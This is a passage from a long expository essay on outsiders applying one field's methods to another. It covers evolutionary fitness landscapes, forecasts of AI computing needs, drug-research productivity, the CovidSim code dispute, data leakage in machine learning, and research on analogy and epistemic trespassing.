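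On a smooth landscape this is reasonable. If each of *n* genes has two alleles, and one is better whatever the other genes are, a population needs at most *n* uphill steps to reach the peak, where each step is a mutation that spreads to everyone.

Interactions between genes can force detours. Take three genes, with alleles *a* or *A*, *b* or *B*, and *c* or *C*. Suppose *ABc* is fitter than *abc*, but changing only *a* or only *b* is harmful. The population may still be able to get there by way of the third gene:

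*abc* → *abC* → *AbC* → *ABC* → *ABc*.

Selection can take this route if fitness rises at every step, but the route takes four mutations to make two lasting changes, because one mutation adds *C* and another removes it. With more genes, a detour can contain other detours.

Kaznatcheev studied the NK model, in which the contribution of each of *n* genes to fitness depends on *K* others. He proved that when *K* is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, where *c* is a fixed positive number. When *n* is large, a population starting at one of these points would keep improving for a very long time before reaching a peak.

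Kaznatcheev also showed that finding a local peak in the NK model is as hard as any problem in the class PLS (polynomial local search). In these problems, a computer can quickly score a candidate and find a better neighbour if there is one. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves all such problems, but nobody had proved this when he wrote. If they are right, no evolutionary process that a computer can simulate in polynomial time will reach a peak quickly on every NK landscape, even with sex, drift or larger mutations. The result about uphill paths doesn't depend on this assumption.

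Even a landscape with one peak can be slow to climb. Kaznatcheev adapted a theorem by Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó about landscapes on which every point has an uphill path to the peak of at most *n* steps. A population that takes random uphill steps will usually miss the short path, and the number of steps it needs grows faster than any polynomial in *n*.

These results concern the worst case on landscapes that don't change. They show that hard landscapes exist, but not that real species live on them. The largest experimental landscape Kaznatcheev cited covered 418 of the 512 combinations at nine positions, which is far too small to settle whether they do. He also discussed a long-running experiment in which *E. coli* kept gaining fitness for over 50,000 generations in a constant environment. We would expect this on a hard landscape, but as he noted, the bacteria might instead have been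 moving from one easily reached peak to another.

Later work makes it clearer what to look for. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, built hard landscapes from a simple chain of eight-gene groups, in which only neighbouring groups interact. If each added group doubled the number of steps, 50 groups (400 genes) would require about 10¹⁵. On the other hand, Kaznatcheev (2026), in *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter*, proved that climbing is quick when all interactions involve a few central genes. With *k* central genes out of *n*, random uphill steps reach a peak after an average of at most

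2ᵏ × *n*(*n* − *k*)

steps. With 100 genes, 3 of them central, this is 77,600. With 30 central genes, the limit rises to about 7.5 trillion, although a particular landscape may need far fewer. Biologists could therefore learn something about how fast a species might adapt from a map of which genes affect one another's contribution to fitness.

Of the work described here, Kaznatcheev's is the most informative for biologists, because it uses their own model to question their frequent assumption that populations are near a fitness peak. If populations can be far from any peak for millions of generations, a feature that looks imperfect needn't be a compromise or a leftover from an earlier environment. Selection might just not have improved it yet. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) reached a compatible conclusion using a different approach in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*.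 They found that on many landscapes, the time needed to find a useful new genetic sequence grows exponentially with its length, even if selection favours steps towards it from far away.

In psychology, one response to the problem that ideal reasoning takes too long is to propose that evolution gave people a collection of quick rules of thumb. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that this only moves the difficulty to evolution, because no algorithm can reliably find a good collection in polynomial time. The paper treats evolution as random mutation, reproduction and selection, without assuming that it has a goal.

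### Does evolution write programs?

None of these results shows that evolution programs organisms. Brette thinks that programming requires a goal, so he says that anyone who claims literally that evolution programmed the brain is describing intelligent design, not Darwinism. He adds that mutations are unlike a programmer's edits. A programmer can alter one chosen line, but no mutation is an instruction to connect two particular neurons. A mutation changes a protein or how much of it a cell makes, which may produce a slightly larger brain or an extra fold.

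In the comments on *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, Byrnes replies that we are right to say the human eye is designed to form images, even though nobody drew up plans for it. He calls this "design without a designer" and thinks the brain's algorithm arose the same way. One reader objected even to the word "design", pointing out that the builder of a mechanical adder probably starts with a diagram of its logic and then makes a machine to match, whereas nothing like that diagram existed before the brain.

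Byrnes is right that a structure can have a function without anyone having intended it, but Brette doesn't claim that only a mind can produce something that works well. A lens focuses light well but contains no instructions. So to show that selection produces programs, Byrnes would need evidence of instructions in the organism, and the evidence for a genetic program is mixed.

Brette's requirement of a goal also has a complication. Engineers sometimes create software by making random changes to many programs and keeping the ones that perform best. The result is a program, though nobody wrote its instructions with a goal in mind. Natural selection could therefore produce a program too, but it would not be a programmer, because nobody chose the test that organisms have to pass, as the engineer did for the software.

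### Evolution as an estimate of what AI might cost

People have also used the comparison to forecast artificial intelligence. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it might take to create AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra reasoned that evolution had produced human intelligence, so a search using as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history should be enough. The draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put this rough upper bound at about 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations, excluding those needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that evolution and AI designers use computation in such different ways that we can learn almost nothing about one from the total for the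 other. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the largest known training run up to 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which makes Cotra's bound some 200 trillion times larger. AI systems already write complex software and prove new mathematical theorems, so the bound may well be true, but it is much too high to help predict when such abilities will arrive.

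## What happened when engineers applied their own field's standards to medicine, epidemiology and biology?

Cotra used a total from biology to forecast what engineers might build. Engineers have also done the reverse, judging medicine and biology by standards that work in their own field: how fast products improve, whether code passes its tests, and how well a model scores on data it wasn't trained on. Four such episodes became well known because people thought something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often engineers err in other sciences. An outsider's method that works may become part of the field without much argument. In the two episodes about machine learning, many of the people who made the mistakes were not outsiders.

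### Andrew Grove and the drug industry

In November 2007 Andrew Grove, the former chief executive of Intel, told the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience that medical researchers should learn from the chip industry. Grove had survived prostate cancer and now had Parkinson's disease. During his decades at Intel, the number of transistors on a chip had grown more than a millionfold, but the main drug for Parkinson's was still L-dopa, as it had been in the 1960s. He gave his reasons to the journalist Sharon Begley in an interview for Newsweek, *A Research Revolution* (2007):

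- drug companies lack the urgency of high-tech firms, which care above all about getting a product to customers quickly;
- they abandon a drug that does no better than a placebo on average, although it may have helped some of the patients;
- researchers neglect biomarkers, such as chemicals in the blood, that would show whether a drug is working;
- peer review rewards people who agree with the prevailing ideas.

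Derek Lowe, a chemist in the drug industry, replied on his blog that medical research is harder than chip research, partly because "we didn't build" living things. Pande (2018), in *How to Engineer Biology*, quotes Lowe's argument that people understand chips better for having built them from the ground up, whereas life had been evolving for a few billion years before biologists began to study it. According to an article in strategy+business, a chip maker knows all about the system the chip has to fit and can have the neighbouring parts adjusted, while a drug developer understands only pieces of the body, can't redesign the liver to suit the drug, and has to deal with a slightly different body in every patient.

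Some engineers have doubted that the body is so complicated. In a debate described in The Daily Beast's *Biologists Are From Mars, Engineers Are From Venus* (2015), the investor Vinod Khosla called it "just a few thousand metabolic interacting pathways". Even if that count is right, the body could still be hard to understand. The 6502 processor has only a few thousand transistors, and the standard methods of neuroscience failed to explain it. Three thousand pathways also form about 4.5 million pairs, any of which might interact.

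One of Grove's better complaints was about failed trials. At Intel, he said, people assumed a failure had a reason and looked for the "gold nugget". HCPLive gives a medical example that supports him. The drug ICI 46,474 failed as a contraceptive and might have been forgotten if Craig Jordan had not studied it for another purpose. It became an important breast cancer treatment under the name tamoxifen.

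An average can certainly hide a useful drug. Suppose patients' scores on a symptom scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a drug improves the score by 10 points in one patient out of five and does nothing for the rest. The average improvement is 2 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of *d* points, a trial needs about

*n* = 16 × (10/*d*)²

patients in each group. That is 16 patients if everyone responds, but 400 if only a fifth do, so a trial of ordinary size could easily miss the effect.

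A search for hidden successes also finds false ones. If a drug is useless and researchers check 20 separate groups of patients, using the usual threshold of a 1-in-20 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. In a large trial of aspirin after heart attacks, published in 1988, researchers made this point by dividing their patients by star sign. Aspirin saved lives overall, but seemed slightly harmful to people born under Gemini or Libra.

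Grove's method for learning from failure relied on repeating tests quickly and cheaply, which isn't possible with drug trials. An engineer who thinks he has found the cause of a fault can test a fix on the next batch of chips, but a drug company that thinks it has found the patients who benefit has to run another trial, which may take years.

Star Chamber's *Grove* (2007), a blog post written that week, agrees that Grove was unfair to the industry but notes that Lowe did not address Grove's criticism of peer review.

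### Cheaper tools and dearer drugs

Pande's essay was a late reply to Lowe. He accepted that biologists are still discovering how life works, but argued that we can engineer the tools we use on it. One of his examples was CAR-T therapy, in which researchers combine known protein parts to make a patient's immune cells attack a cancer. He recommended building with standard parts, using robots to make experiments repeatable, and setting measurable targets. Pande had a financial interest in this view because he led Andreessen Horowitz's venture capital investments in companies that combine biology with computing.

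CAR-T and engineered gene circuits like Cello's are real successes, but Pande's arithmetic is less convincing. He writes that improvements of 30 per cent a year made chips, storage and genomics 1,000 times cheaper in a decade. A cost that falls by 30 per cent a year falls only about 35-fold in ten years. To fall a thousandfold, it has to halve every year.

He also points out that the cost of genomics has fallen more than a millionfold in two decades, and asks why other areas of biology can't do the same. The history of drug research suggests an answer. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell describes how DNA sequencing, chemical screening and other tools became far cheaper or faster between 1950 and 2010. Over the same period, the number of new drugs that the US regulator approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation,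 fell about a hundredfold, halving roughly every nine years. ("Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years.) Approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year, while spending per approval grew.

Scannell thinks that old drugs are part of the reason. A good drug becomes cheap once its patent expires and still works as well as before, so a new drug for the same disease has to beat it. Companies therefore move on to diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's. Laboratory tests for these diseases often have poor predictive validity, meaning that the drugs that do best in animals or cells are not the ones that do best in patients. Begley quotes a similar complaint from Steinman, a Rockefeller University researcher, that most of the best people study laboratory animals and that this has not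 produced cures.

A simple calculation shows how much predictive validity matters. Suppose a company tests *N* candidate drugs in the laboratory and picks the one with the highest score. If scores and true benefits both follow a bell curve, with a correlation ρ between them, the expected benefit of the chosen drug is

ρ × *m*(*N*)

standard deviations above the average candidate. Here *m*(*N*) is how far the highest of *N* random scores typically lies above the average, which is about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 candidates and 3.9 for 10,000.

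| Correlation between laboratory score and benefit | Best of 100 candidates | Best of 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.16 |

The better test finds a better drug among 100 candidates than the worse test finds among 10,000. Scannell and Jim Bosley made this kind of argument in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) and concluded that changing the correlation by only 0.1 can matter as much as changing the number of candidates tenfold, or even a hundredfold.

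If this is right, Grove was wrong about urgency, because a company that hurries with a misleading test mostly gets misleading answers sooner. But he was right that researchers need better biomarkers, which would show early in a trial whether a drug was working in people. He was also right that genetic differences between patients might be hiding drugs' useful effects. Drug research has become modestly more productive since about 2010, and Scannell attributes this partly to genetic methods that match patients with the causes of their disease. These methods have worked best for rare diseases with simple genetic causes, so the newer drugs tend to suit fewer patients.

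Grove died in 2016, when L-dopa was still the standard treatment for Parkinson's. Pande has since left Andreessen Horowitz to start a smaller fund. The introduction to a later interview, *We're not doing 30 bets a year*, reports that he still thinks biology is turning into engineering, but also that clinical trials are "still brutally expensive".

### Programmers and the epidemic model

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published Report 9, which predicted about half a million deaths from Covid-19 in Britain if nobody acted to slow the virus. The country went into lockdown soon after. The group's model, CovidSim, simulates individual people in their homes, schools and workplaces, with a chance that the virus spreads when they meet. The group released the code in April, after programmers from Microsoft and elsewhere had helped tidy it.

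Other programmers were appalled by the code. *Code Review of Ferguson's Model* (Denim, 2020), by a pseudonymous programmer who claimed 30 years' experience, including eight at Google, found no working regression tests, which automatically check that a change hasn't broken something else. Many formulas had no explanation, and the original program had been a single file of 15,000 lines. In *Modelling behind lockdown was an unreliable buggy mess, claim experts* (Boland and Zolfagharifard, 2020), David Richards, who co-founded a software company, said his company would fire anyone who wrote code like this.

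The most serious complaint was that the same inputs could produce different results. CovidSim uses random numbers to decide, for instance, whether one person infects another. A computer generates them from a starting value called a seed, so two runs with the same seed should match exactly. But when a team at Edinburgh University switched to a faster way of loading data, the predictions differed by about 80,000 deaths after 80 simulated days.

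Imperial's programmers traced this to a change that had made the two ways of loading data use different random numbers. In effect, the Edinburgh team had compared runs with two different seeds. Chance can have large effects in the early days of an epidemic. If deaths double every four days, a run in which the virus takes off four days later will have half as many deaths on any given day of the growth phase, even if the final totals are nearly the same.

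The Imperial group replied that the model was random anyway and that users should average many runs. Averaging helps with some bugs but not others. If single runs typically differ from the average by 20 per cent, the average of ten runs will typically be off by about 6 per cent (20/√10), so a bug that only swaps one set of random numbers for another does little harm. But a bug that adds 20 per cent to the deaths in every run will add 20 per cent to the average of any number of runs, and it is harder to find if the program gives a different answer each time. The programmers were right to want exact repeatability and proper tests. The Spectator Australia noted that errors in far simpler models had drastically changed their conclusions.

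Denim went much further, concluding that journals should retract every paper based on the code, that governments should stop funding academic epidemiology, and that insurance companies should do the work instead. These conclusions don't follow from the faults in the code. A company that sells accounting software knows the right answer and can treat any other as a failure, but nobody in March 2020 knew the right number of deaths, and an epidemic model can be useful if it gives a reasonable range. Denim recognised part of this problem, admitting that it was unclear what regression tests would mean for a model whose correct output nobody knows until later.

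The mathematician Stephen Eglen then checked whether the results could be reproduced. According to the University of Cambridge, he ran the tidied-up code and got output identical to the files Ferguson had produced with it. Most of his numbers were within 5 per cent of those in Report 9, and the trends were the same. CODECHECK (2020), a project Eglen had co-founded to check scientific programs, certified the reproduction on 29 May.

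Denim had suggested that the numbers in Report 9 might be impossible to reproduce, but Eglen reproduced them approximately. Because he used the group's own code and did not review its epidemiology, his check did not show that the numbers were correct.

A formula much older than CovidSim gives a rough independent check on the half-million deaths. Let *R*₀ be the number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If everyone mixes at random and nobody changes their behaviour, the share *z* of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

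*z* = 1 − e^(−*R*₀*z*).

Report 9 assumed an *R*₀ of 2.4, which gives a *z* of about 88 per cent. It also assumed that the disease kills 0.9 per cent of those infected. In a population of 65 million, this comes to about 510,000 deaths, the same as Report 9's figure for Great Britain. The match is partly luck, because CovidSim doesn't assume random mixing and had only about 81 per cent of people infected. Even so, the prediction clearly didn't depend on a bug in CovidSim, but it did depend heavily on the assumptions. Whatever the quality of the code, halving the assumed death rate to 0.45 per cent would roughly halve the number of deaths both methods predict.

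Ministers needed CovidSim to predict what would happen if schools closed or people with symptoms stayed at home, which the formula can't do. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, studied how much these predictions depend on the inputs. They found that 19 of CovidSim's 940 parameters affected the results most, and that the model amplified uncertainty about these by up to 300 per cent. If that means roughly a factor of three, a 20 per cent uncertainty in the inputs could become a 60 per cent uncertainty in the death count.

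Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) reports that half of the variation came from three parameters: the disease's latency period (roughly the time between catching it and becoming infectious), how long infected people waited before isolating themselves, and how well social distancing worked. Programmers could not have found the right values by reading the code, and the last two depended partly on what the government told people to do. Edeling and colleagues also found that the model fitted later data poorly, and that uncertainty about its parameters did not fully explain the poor fit. The structure of the model and the choice of scenarios also mattered.

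In Communications of the ACM, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge judged that the criticisms of the programming were perhaps justified but that the model was "not fundamentally flawed". Ferguson said in his defence that there had been no time for more careful engineering. Wooldridge thought governments should have well-engineered, openly tested pandemic models with explicit assumptions ready before they need them. Some of CovidSim's assumptions were hidden in the code, so the poor programming made it harder for epidemiologists to debate what mattered most.

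### When the answers leak into the test

Machine-learning engineers judge a model by training it on some of the data, testing it on the rest, and reporting how often it is right. In a competition, the organisers usually keep the test answers to themselves, but a scientist who borrows the method usually prepares both the training and the test data. Information about the answers can then slip into the model by accident, a problem engineers call data leakage.

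In 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a survey of leakage in research that uses machine learning, which found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By 2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, including medicine, genomics, law and computer security. The list includes only published errors, so it doesn't show what share of papers have them. Computer security is among the fields, which suggests that knowing about computers isn't enough to prevent leakage.

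They looked most closely at research on predicting civil wars. Four papers reported that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted factors to estimate a probability. All four contained leaks. One paper filled gaps in its data before setting aside the part for testing, and two others reused that paper's data.

Suppose a researcher has a table listing each country's economic growth and whether a civil war began there, but most of the growth figures are missing.

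1. The researcher uses a program that fills each gap with the average for similar countries, and the program counts countries as similar if they had the same outcome.
2. Countries with a war and no growth figure all get the average for countries with wars, say −2 per cent. Peaceful countries with no figure get 3 per cent.
3. The researcher sets aside a fifth of the countries for testing and hides their outcomes.
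4. The model learns from the other countries that −2 usually means war and 3 usually means peace.
5. In the test, the model sees −2 or 3 for most countries and gets nearly all of them right.

Hiding the outcomes in step 3 came too late, because the growth values filled in during step 2 already depended on them. The model would do well on the test countries even if growth had nothing to do with war, since the two averages would almost always differ slightly by chance. It would fail on next year's wars, because nobody can fill a gap using an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The remedy is to set the test countries aside first and work out how to fill the gaps without using their outcomes. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in the four papers, the complex models did little better than logistic regression.

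A programmer could find that leak by reading the code, but finding others requires knowledge of the subject. In one study that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, researchers predicted who would develop high blood pressure using data that included whether patients were taking drugs for it. The code could have been correct and the training and test patients completely separate, but anyone who knew what the drugs were for would see that the data already indicated who had the condition.

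In 2024 Kapoor, Narayanan and researchers from several other fields published a checklist of 32 questions for papers that use machine learning. The questions include whether the test data resemble the cases the paper draws conclusions about, since a good test score is useful only if they do.

### Hundreds of enzymes, checked one at a time

Biologists don't know what many genes do, even in *E. coli*, which they have studied for more than a century. In 2023 Gi Bae Kim, Sang Yup Lee and colleagues published a model that uses an enzyme's amino acid sequence to predict which chemical reaction the enzyme speeds up. They trained it on about 22 million enzymes and applied it to more than 450 *E. coli* proteins with unknown functions. They tested three of the predictions in the laboratory and reported that all three were right. Lee is a leading engineer of bacterial metabolism, so the team had expertise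 in biology.

Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, recognised one of the three. The model predicted that a protein called YciO does the same job as a related protein, TsaC. Her group had studied both proteins years earlier. *E. coli* dies without the gene for TsaC, even when it still has the gene for YciO, so YciO can't be doing TsaC's job in the living cell. The activity that Kim and colleagues had measured in YciO was also more than 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's.

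De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues then checked the predictions individually, using published experiments and other evidence about each gene. They found several kinds of problem:

| Problem | What the checkers found |
|---|---|
| The prediction was not new | 135 of the functions were already listed in UniProt, the database that supplied the training data |
| The same function turned up too often | 148 predictions repeated very specific functions, some of them for as many as 12 genes |
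| The function made no sense in this organism | the model assigned one protein a role in making mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not make |
| The model confused related proteins | YciO resembles TsaC but does a different job |

The 135 predictions in the first row may well be correct, but they aren't discoveries. The repeated predictions are more worrying, because a bacterium has little use for a dozen different enzymes that carry out the same specialised reaction. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues concluded that the model had mostly failed to make new predictions and made basic errors that human experts avoid.

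The usual test for such a model was part of the problem. Engineers hold back some enzymes with known functions and see whether the model can identify them. This fairly tests whether the model recognises functions that biologists have catalogued. But many of the mysterious proteins in *E. coli* may be mysterious because they do something that isn't in the catalogue, and some may not be enzymes at all. Unless its designers let it answer "unknown", the model will tend to give such a protein the nearest known label. A high score on familiar enzymes doesn't show how often it makes this mistake.

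Three laboratory tests couldn't show it either. If only half the predictions were right, three picked at random would all be right one time in eight. In addition, the test on YciO measured what the protein can do in a test tube, and de Crécy-Lagard's older experiments showed that this wasn't its function in the cell.

Her team published its findings in 2025 and recommended that developers of such models include uncertainty estimates in the output and test for logical failures, such as assigning an organism a reaction it has no use for. The data scientist Rachel Thomas, who wrote about the case that year, noted that the original paper had received far more attention than the correction.

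## When does knowledge of a field beat an outsider's analogy?

De Crécy-Lagard caught the mistake about YciO because she had studied the protein herself. We can't judge from one famous correction how often such knowledge matters. Philosophers and psychologists have examined the question more systematically, and there is evidence on both sides.

### Epistemic trespassing

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later announced that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical studies did not support this, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) describes Pauling as an epistemic trespasser, someone who is competent in one field and passes judgement on another in which they are not.

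Ballantyne thinks expertise consists of enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. A trespasser, someone who judges questions outside their own field, can lack either. A statistician who has never read a drug's trials has the skills but not the evidence. A programmer with a hospital's complete records may not know why doctors order particular tests. People often trespass without noticing on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need several fields to answer. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what caused the extinction that killed the dinosaurs.

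He has no objection to people investigating such questions, only to their holding confident opinions about them. If you know that another field has relevant evidence or skills that you lack, you have a reason to be less sure of your answer, unless you can offer a defence such as one of these:

- the other field has nothing useful to contribute, as with astrology;
- your own field's evidence settles the question;
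- your skills work in the other field too.

Ballantyne thinks these defences are rarely available. People easily dismiss fields they don't know. If one field's evidence settled a question, it would be odd for experts to keep arguing about it. An outsider also usually has no record of success in the new field, like a classical pianist who claims to play jazz without having studied it.

Not knowing another field's methods isn't always a problem. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic who knows two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes several hours. The mechanic can trust the quick test and skip the slow one. Likewise, an outsider's method can be enough if there is good reason to think it reliable for the question. The programmers who criticised CovidSim had a reliable way to find out whether its results were repeatable, but they had no such way to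 decide whether governments should stop funding epidemiologists.

People who realise they are making claims outside their own field can learn the other field or make a narrower claim, such as what follows if the epidemiologists' estimate of the death rate is right. They can also work with someone from the field who will tell them when they are wrong.

Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay within their own fields. This is a little unfair, since Ballantyne suspects that we have to trespass to answer most important questions. The article also asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That objection is harder to answer, because a field's own members usually decide what counts as relevant evidence, and they can be wrong. Levy and Varley's *Mind the guardrails* argues that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence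 more often than most philosophers have recognised. It adds that a trespasser also needs to know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the experts' opinions and debates very seriously.

### Noticing an analogy and using it

Ballantyne's doubts about the third defence come from research on transfer, the use of old knowledge on new problems. Sometimes people transfer a skill too eagerly. In one study, researchers told schoolchildren that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters of them gave a number, including one who added up the animals and answered 36.

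He also cites Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), in which students tried to solve a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in front of it, and a weak ray would affect neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

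Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the many roads leading there, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. Other students read about a general who divides his troops in the same way to put on a parade that the whole country can see. The solution looks the same, but the parade problem is less like the doctor's.

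| What the students read first | Told that it might help? | Proposed rays from several directions |
|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 8% of 50 |
| Parade story | yes | 49% of 45 |
| Fortress story | yes | 76% of 47 |
| Fortress story, memorised with two unrelated stories | yes | 92% of 12 |
| Fortress story, memorised with two unrelated stories | no | 20% of 15 |

The students in the last two rows remembered the fortress story equally well. When another group memorised only the fortress story, 41 per cent found the solution without a hint, and a hint raised this to 76 per cent. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the experiment and also found that the hint helped. According to Pedone (2001), Gick and Holyoak's work from 1980 and 1983 showed that about 10 per cent of people solve the puzzle with no story, 30 per cent with a story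 but no hint, and another 50 per cent after a hint.

Ballantyne presents the fortress story as a case of skills failing to transfer, but most students could use the story once they knew it was relevant. They had usually failed to notice that it was. An engineer who brings a favourite method to biology has a different problem, because he is already convinced that the method is relevant.

Another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments is closer to that situation. They asked 45 students to solve the general's problem themselves and then use their answers as hints for the doctor's. Of the 22 who had sent small groups down different roads, 9 (41 per cent) suggested rays from different directions. Of the 24 who had sent small groups one after another down a single road, 10 (42 per cent) suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with only 3 of the other 21. This doesn't work, because it affects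 the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The bad analogy carried over about as often as the good one, though some students may have seen the flaw, because Gick and Holyoak had asked for every idea, including ones the students later rejected.

### Analogies at laboratory meetings

For *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year with four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university and recorded their weekly meetings. The scientists used 99 analogies in 16 meetings. Forty were to other cases in the same organism, 57 were to a different organism, and only two came from outside biology. In one of those two, a scientist compared a possible chance result from PCR, a method for copying DNA, with a monkey typing Shakespeare.

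The scientists used both distant analogies to explain something to colleagues. All 23 analogies they used to form hypotheses came from biology. Dunbar and Blanchette add in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that scientists' analogies often relied on shared structure rather than superficial resemblance.

Gick and Holyoak's students had trouble noticing useful analogies, but the biologists could also find them by searching a database. A scientist with an unfamiliar gene would type in its sequence, and the database would return similar genes from other organisms. If biologists knew what one of those did, the new gene might do the same. Thirty-one of the 57 analogies between organisms came from searches like this. Biologists also have a reason to expect these analogies to hold, because similar genes often descend from the same ancestral gene. An engineer who compares a gene with a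 line of code has no such reason. Similar genes can still have different functions, though, as YciO and TsaC do.

Biologists at a biology meeting unsurprisingly talk mostly about biology, and Dunbar's figures show which analogies they used but don't measure which would have helped them most. The nearest analogy isn't always the best one. *Kevin Dunbar*, an account of a talk he gave in 2010, reports that laboratories making little progress tended to explain *E. coli* by analogy with other *E. coli*. Temporal-difference learning, which contributed a great deal to the study of dopamine, came from computer science.

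Dunbar's recordings do give a reason to distrust stories of distant analogies leading to great discoveries. At one meeting, a group used several analogies, all from biology, to work out that two separate mechanisms, not one, let certain immune cells enter an organ and cause disease there. A week later, and several times over the next nine months, Dunbar asked the researcher who had presented the work how the discovery happened. The researcher never remembered the analogies. A scientist who later explains a discovery with a striking comparison may therefore have thought of the comparison afterwards.

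### Do experts know what they don't know?

Ballantyne expects many trespassers to be unaware of their mistakes, because recognising them takes the same knowledge they lack. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning studied a related kind of overconfidence in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, they asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance and about 15 financial terms, three of which were invented, including "pre-rated stocks". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In another experiment, self-declared experts still claimed to know invented terms after being warned that some terms were fake.

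Atir and colleagues tested whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming by giving some people an easy quiz on American cities and others a hard quiz or none. The easy quiz made people feel knowledgeable about geography, and they were then more likely than the others to say they knew of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

These results are limited evidence about trespassing, because they don't show that success in engineering makes someone overconfident about cells. People who felt expert in biology claimed to know more about biology than they did, and the effect was specific to the subject. Success in engineering might have that effect on an engineer who thinks of a cell as a machine, and therefore as part of engineering, but nobody in these experiments was in that position.

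Knowing a field well, as opposed to feeling like an expert in it, also seems to help people recognise what they don't know about it. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined 17 of their studies and compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. People who knew more about a subject were less likely to claim knowledge they didn't have. This effect was modest, and strongest among people who saw themselves as experts.

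### When outsiders win

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude. Isaac Newton, who advised the board in charge of the prize, insisted that the answer had to come from astronomy. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a navigator who knows the time at home can work out the ship's longitude by comparing it with the local time. The full prize allowed an error of half a degree, or two minutes of time, so on a six-week voyage the clock could gain or lose only about three seconds a day.

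*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) tells Harrison's story and then examines a modern equivalent. The company InnoCentive posted firms' research problems online, with prizes that averaged about $30,000. The study covered 166 problems from 26 firms, whose own scientists had tried and failed to solve most of them. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166, or 30 per cent.

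Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed people who had submitted solutions and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). The odds of winning rose by about 3.3 per cent with each step up this scale. In one case, a physicist used the principles of electromagnetism to solve a chemical engineering problem.

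This is evidence that distance can help, but the effect is small and uncertain. It was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who worked in teams (*p* = 0.11), although the estimate changed little. People also rated their own distance after the contests ended, so winning or losing might have affected their answers.

The outsiders were not amateurs either. About 65 per cent of those surveyed had doctorates, and winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the others. Nearly three quarters of winners based their entries at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. Still, only 59 of the 993 people who submitted solutions won.

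The contests also suited outsiders because the firms' experts had already tried their usual methods on most of the problems. The problems left over were the ones most likely to need an unusual method. A firm also needs only one good answer. Suppose each outsider independently has a 2 per cent chance of having a method that works. The chance that at least one of 100 outsiders has one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. But about 98 of the 100 entries will be wrong, and someone has to identify them. At InnoCentive the firms' own scientists did this, and they had also helped to write the problems and specify what a solution must achieve.

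Jeppesen and Lakhani's results fit Ballantyne's advice better than they first appear to, because the outsiders suggested answers and people who knew the field decided which were right.

### What engineers gave neuroscience

Engineers have probably helped neuroscience most by building tools. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell depended on one of these, the voltage clamp, which the American biophysicist Kenneth Cole had developed in the 1940s. The current *I* across a cell's membrane has two parts,

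*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *I*ᵢₒₙ,

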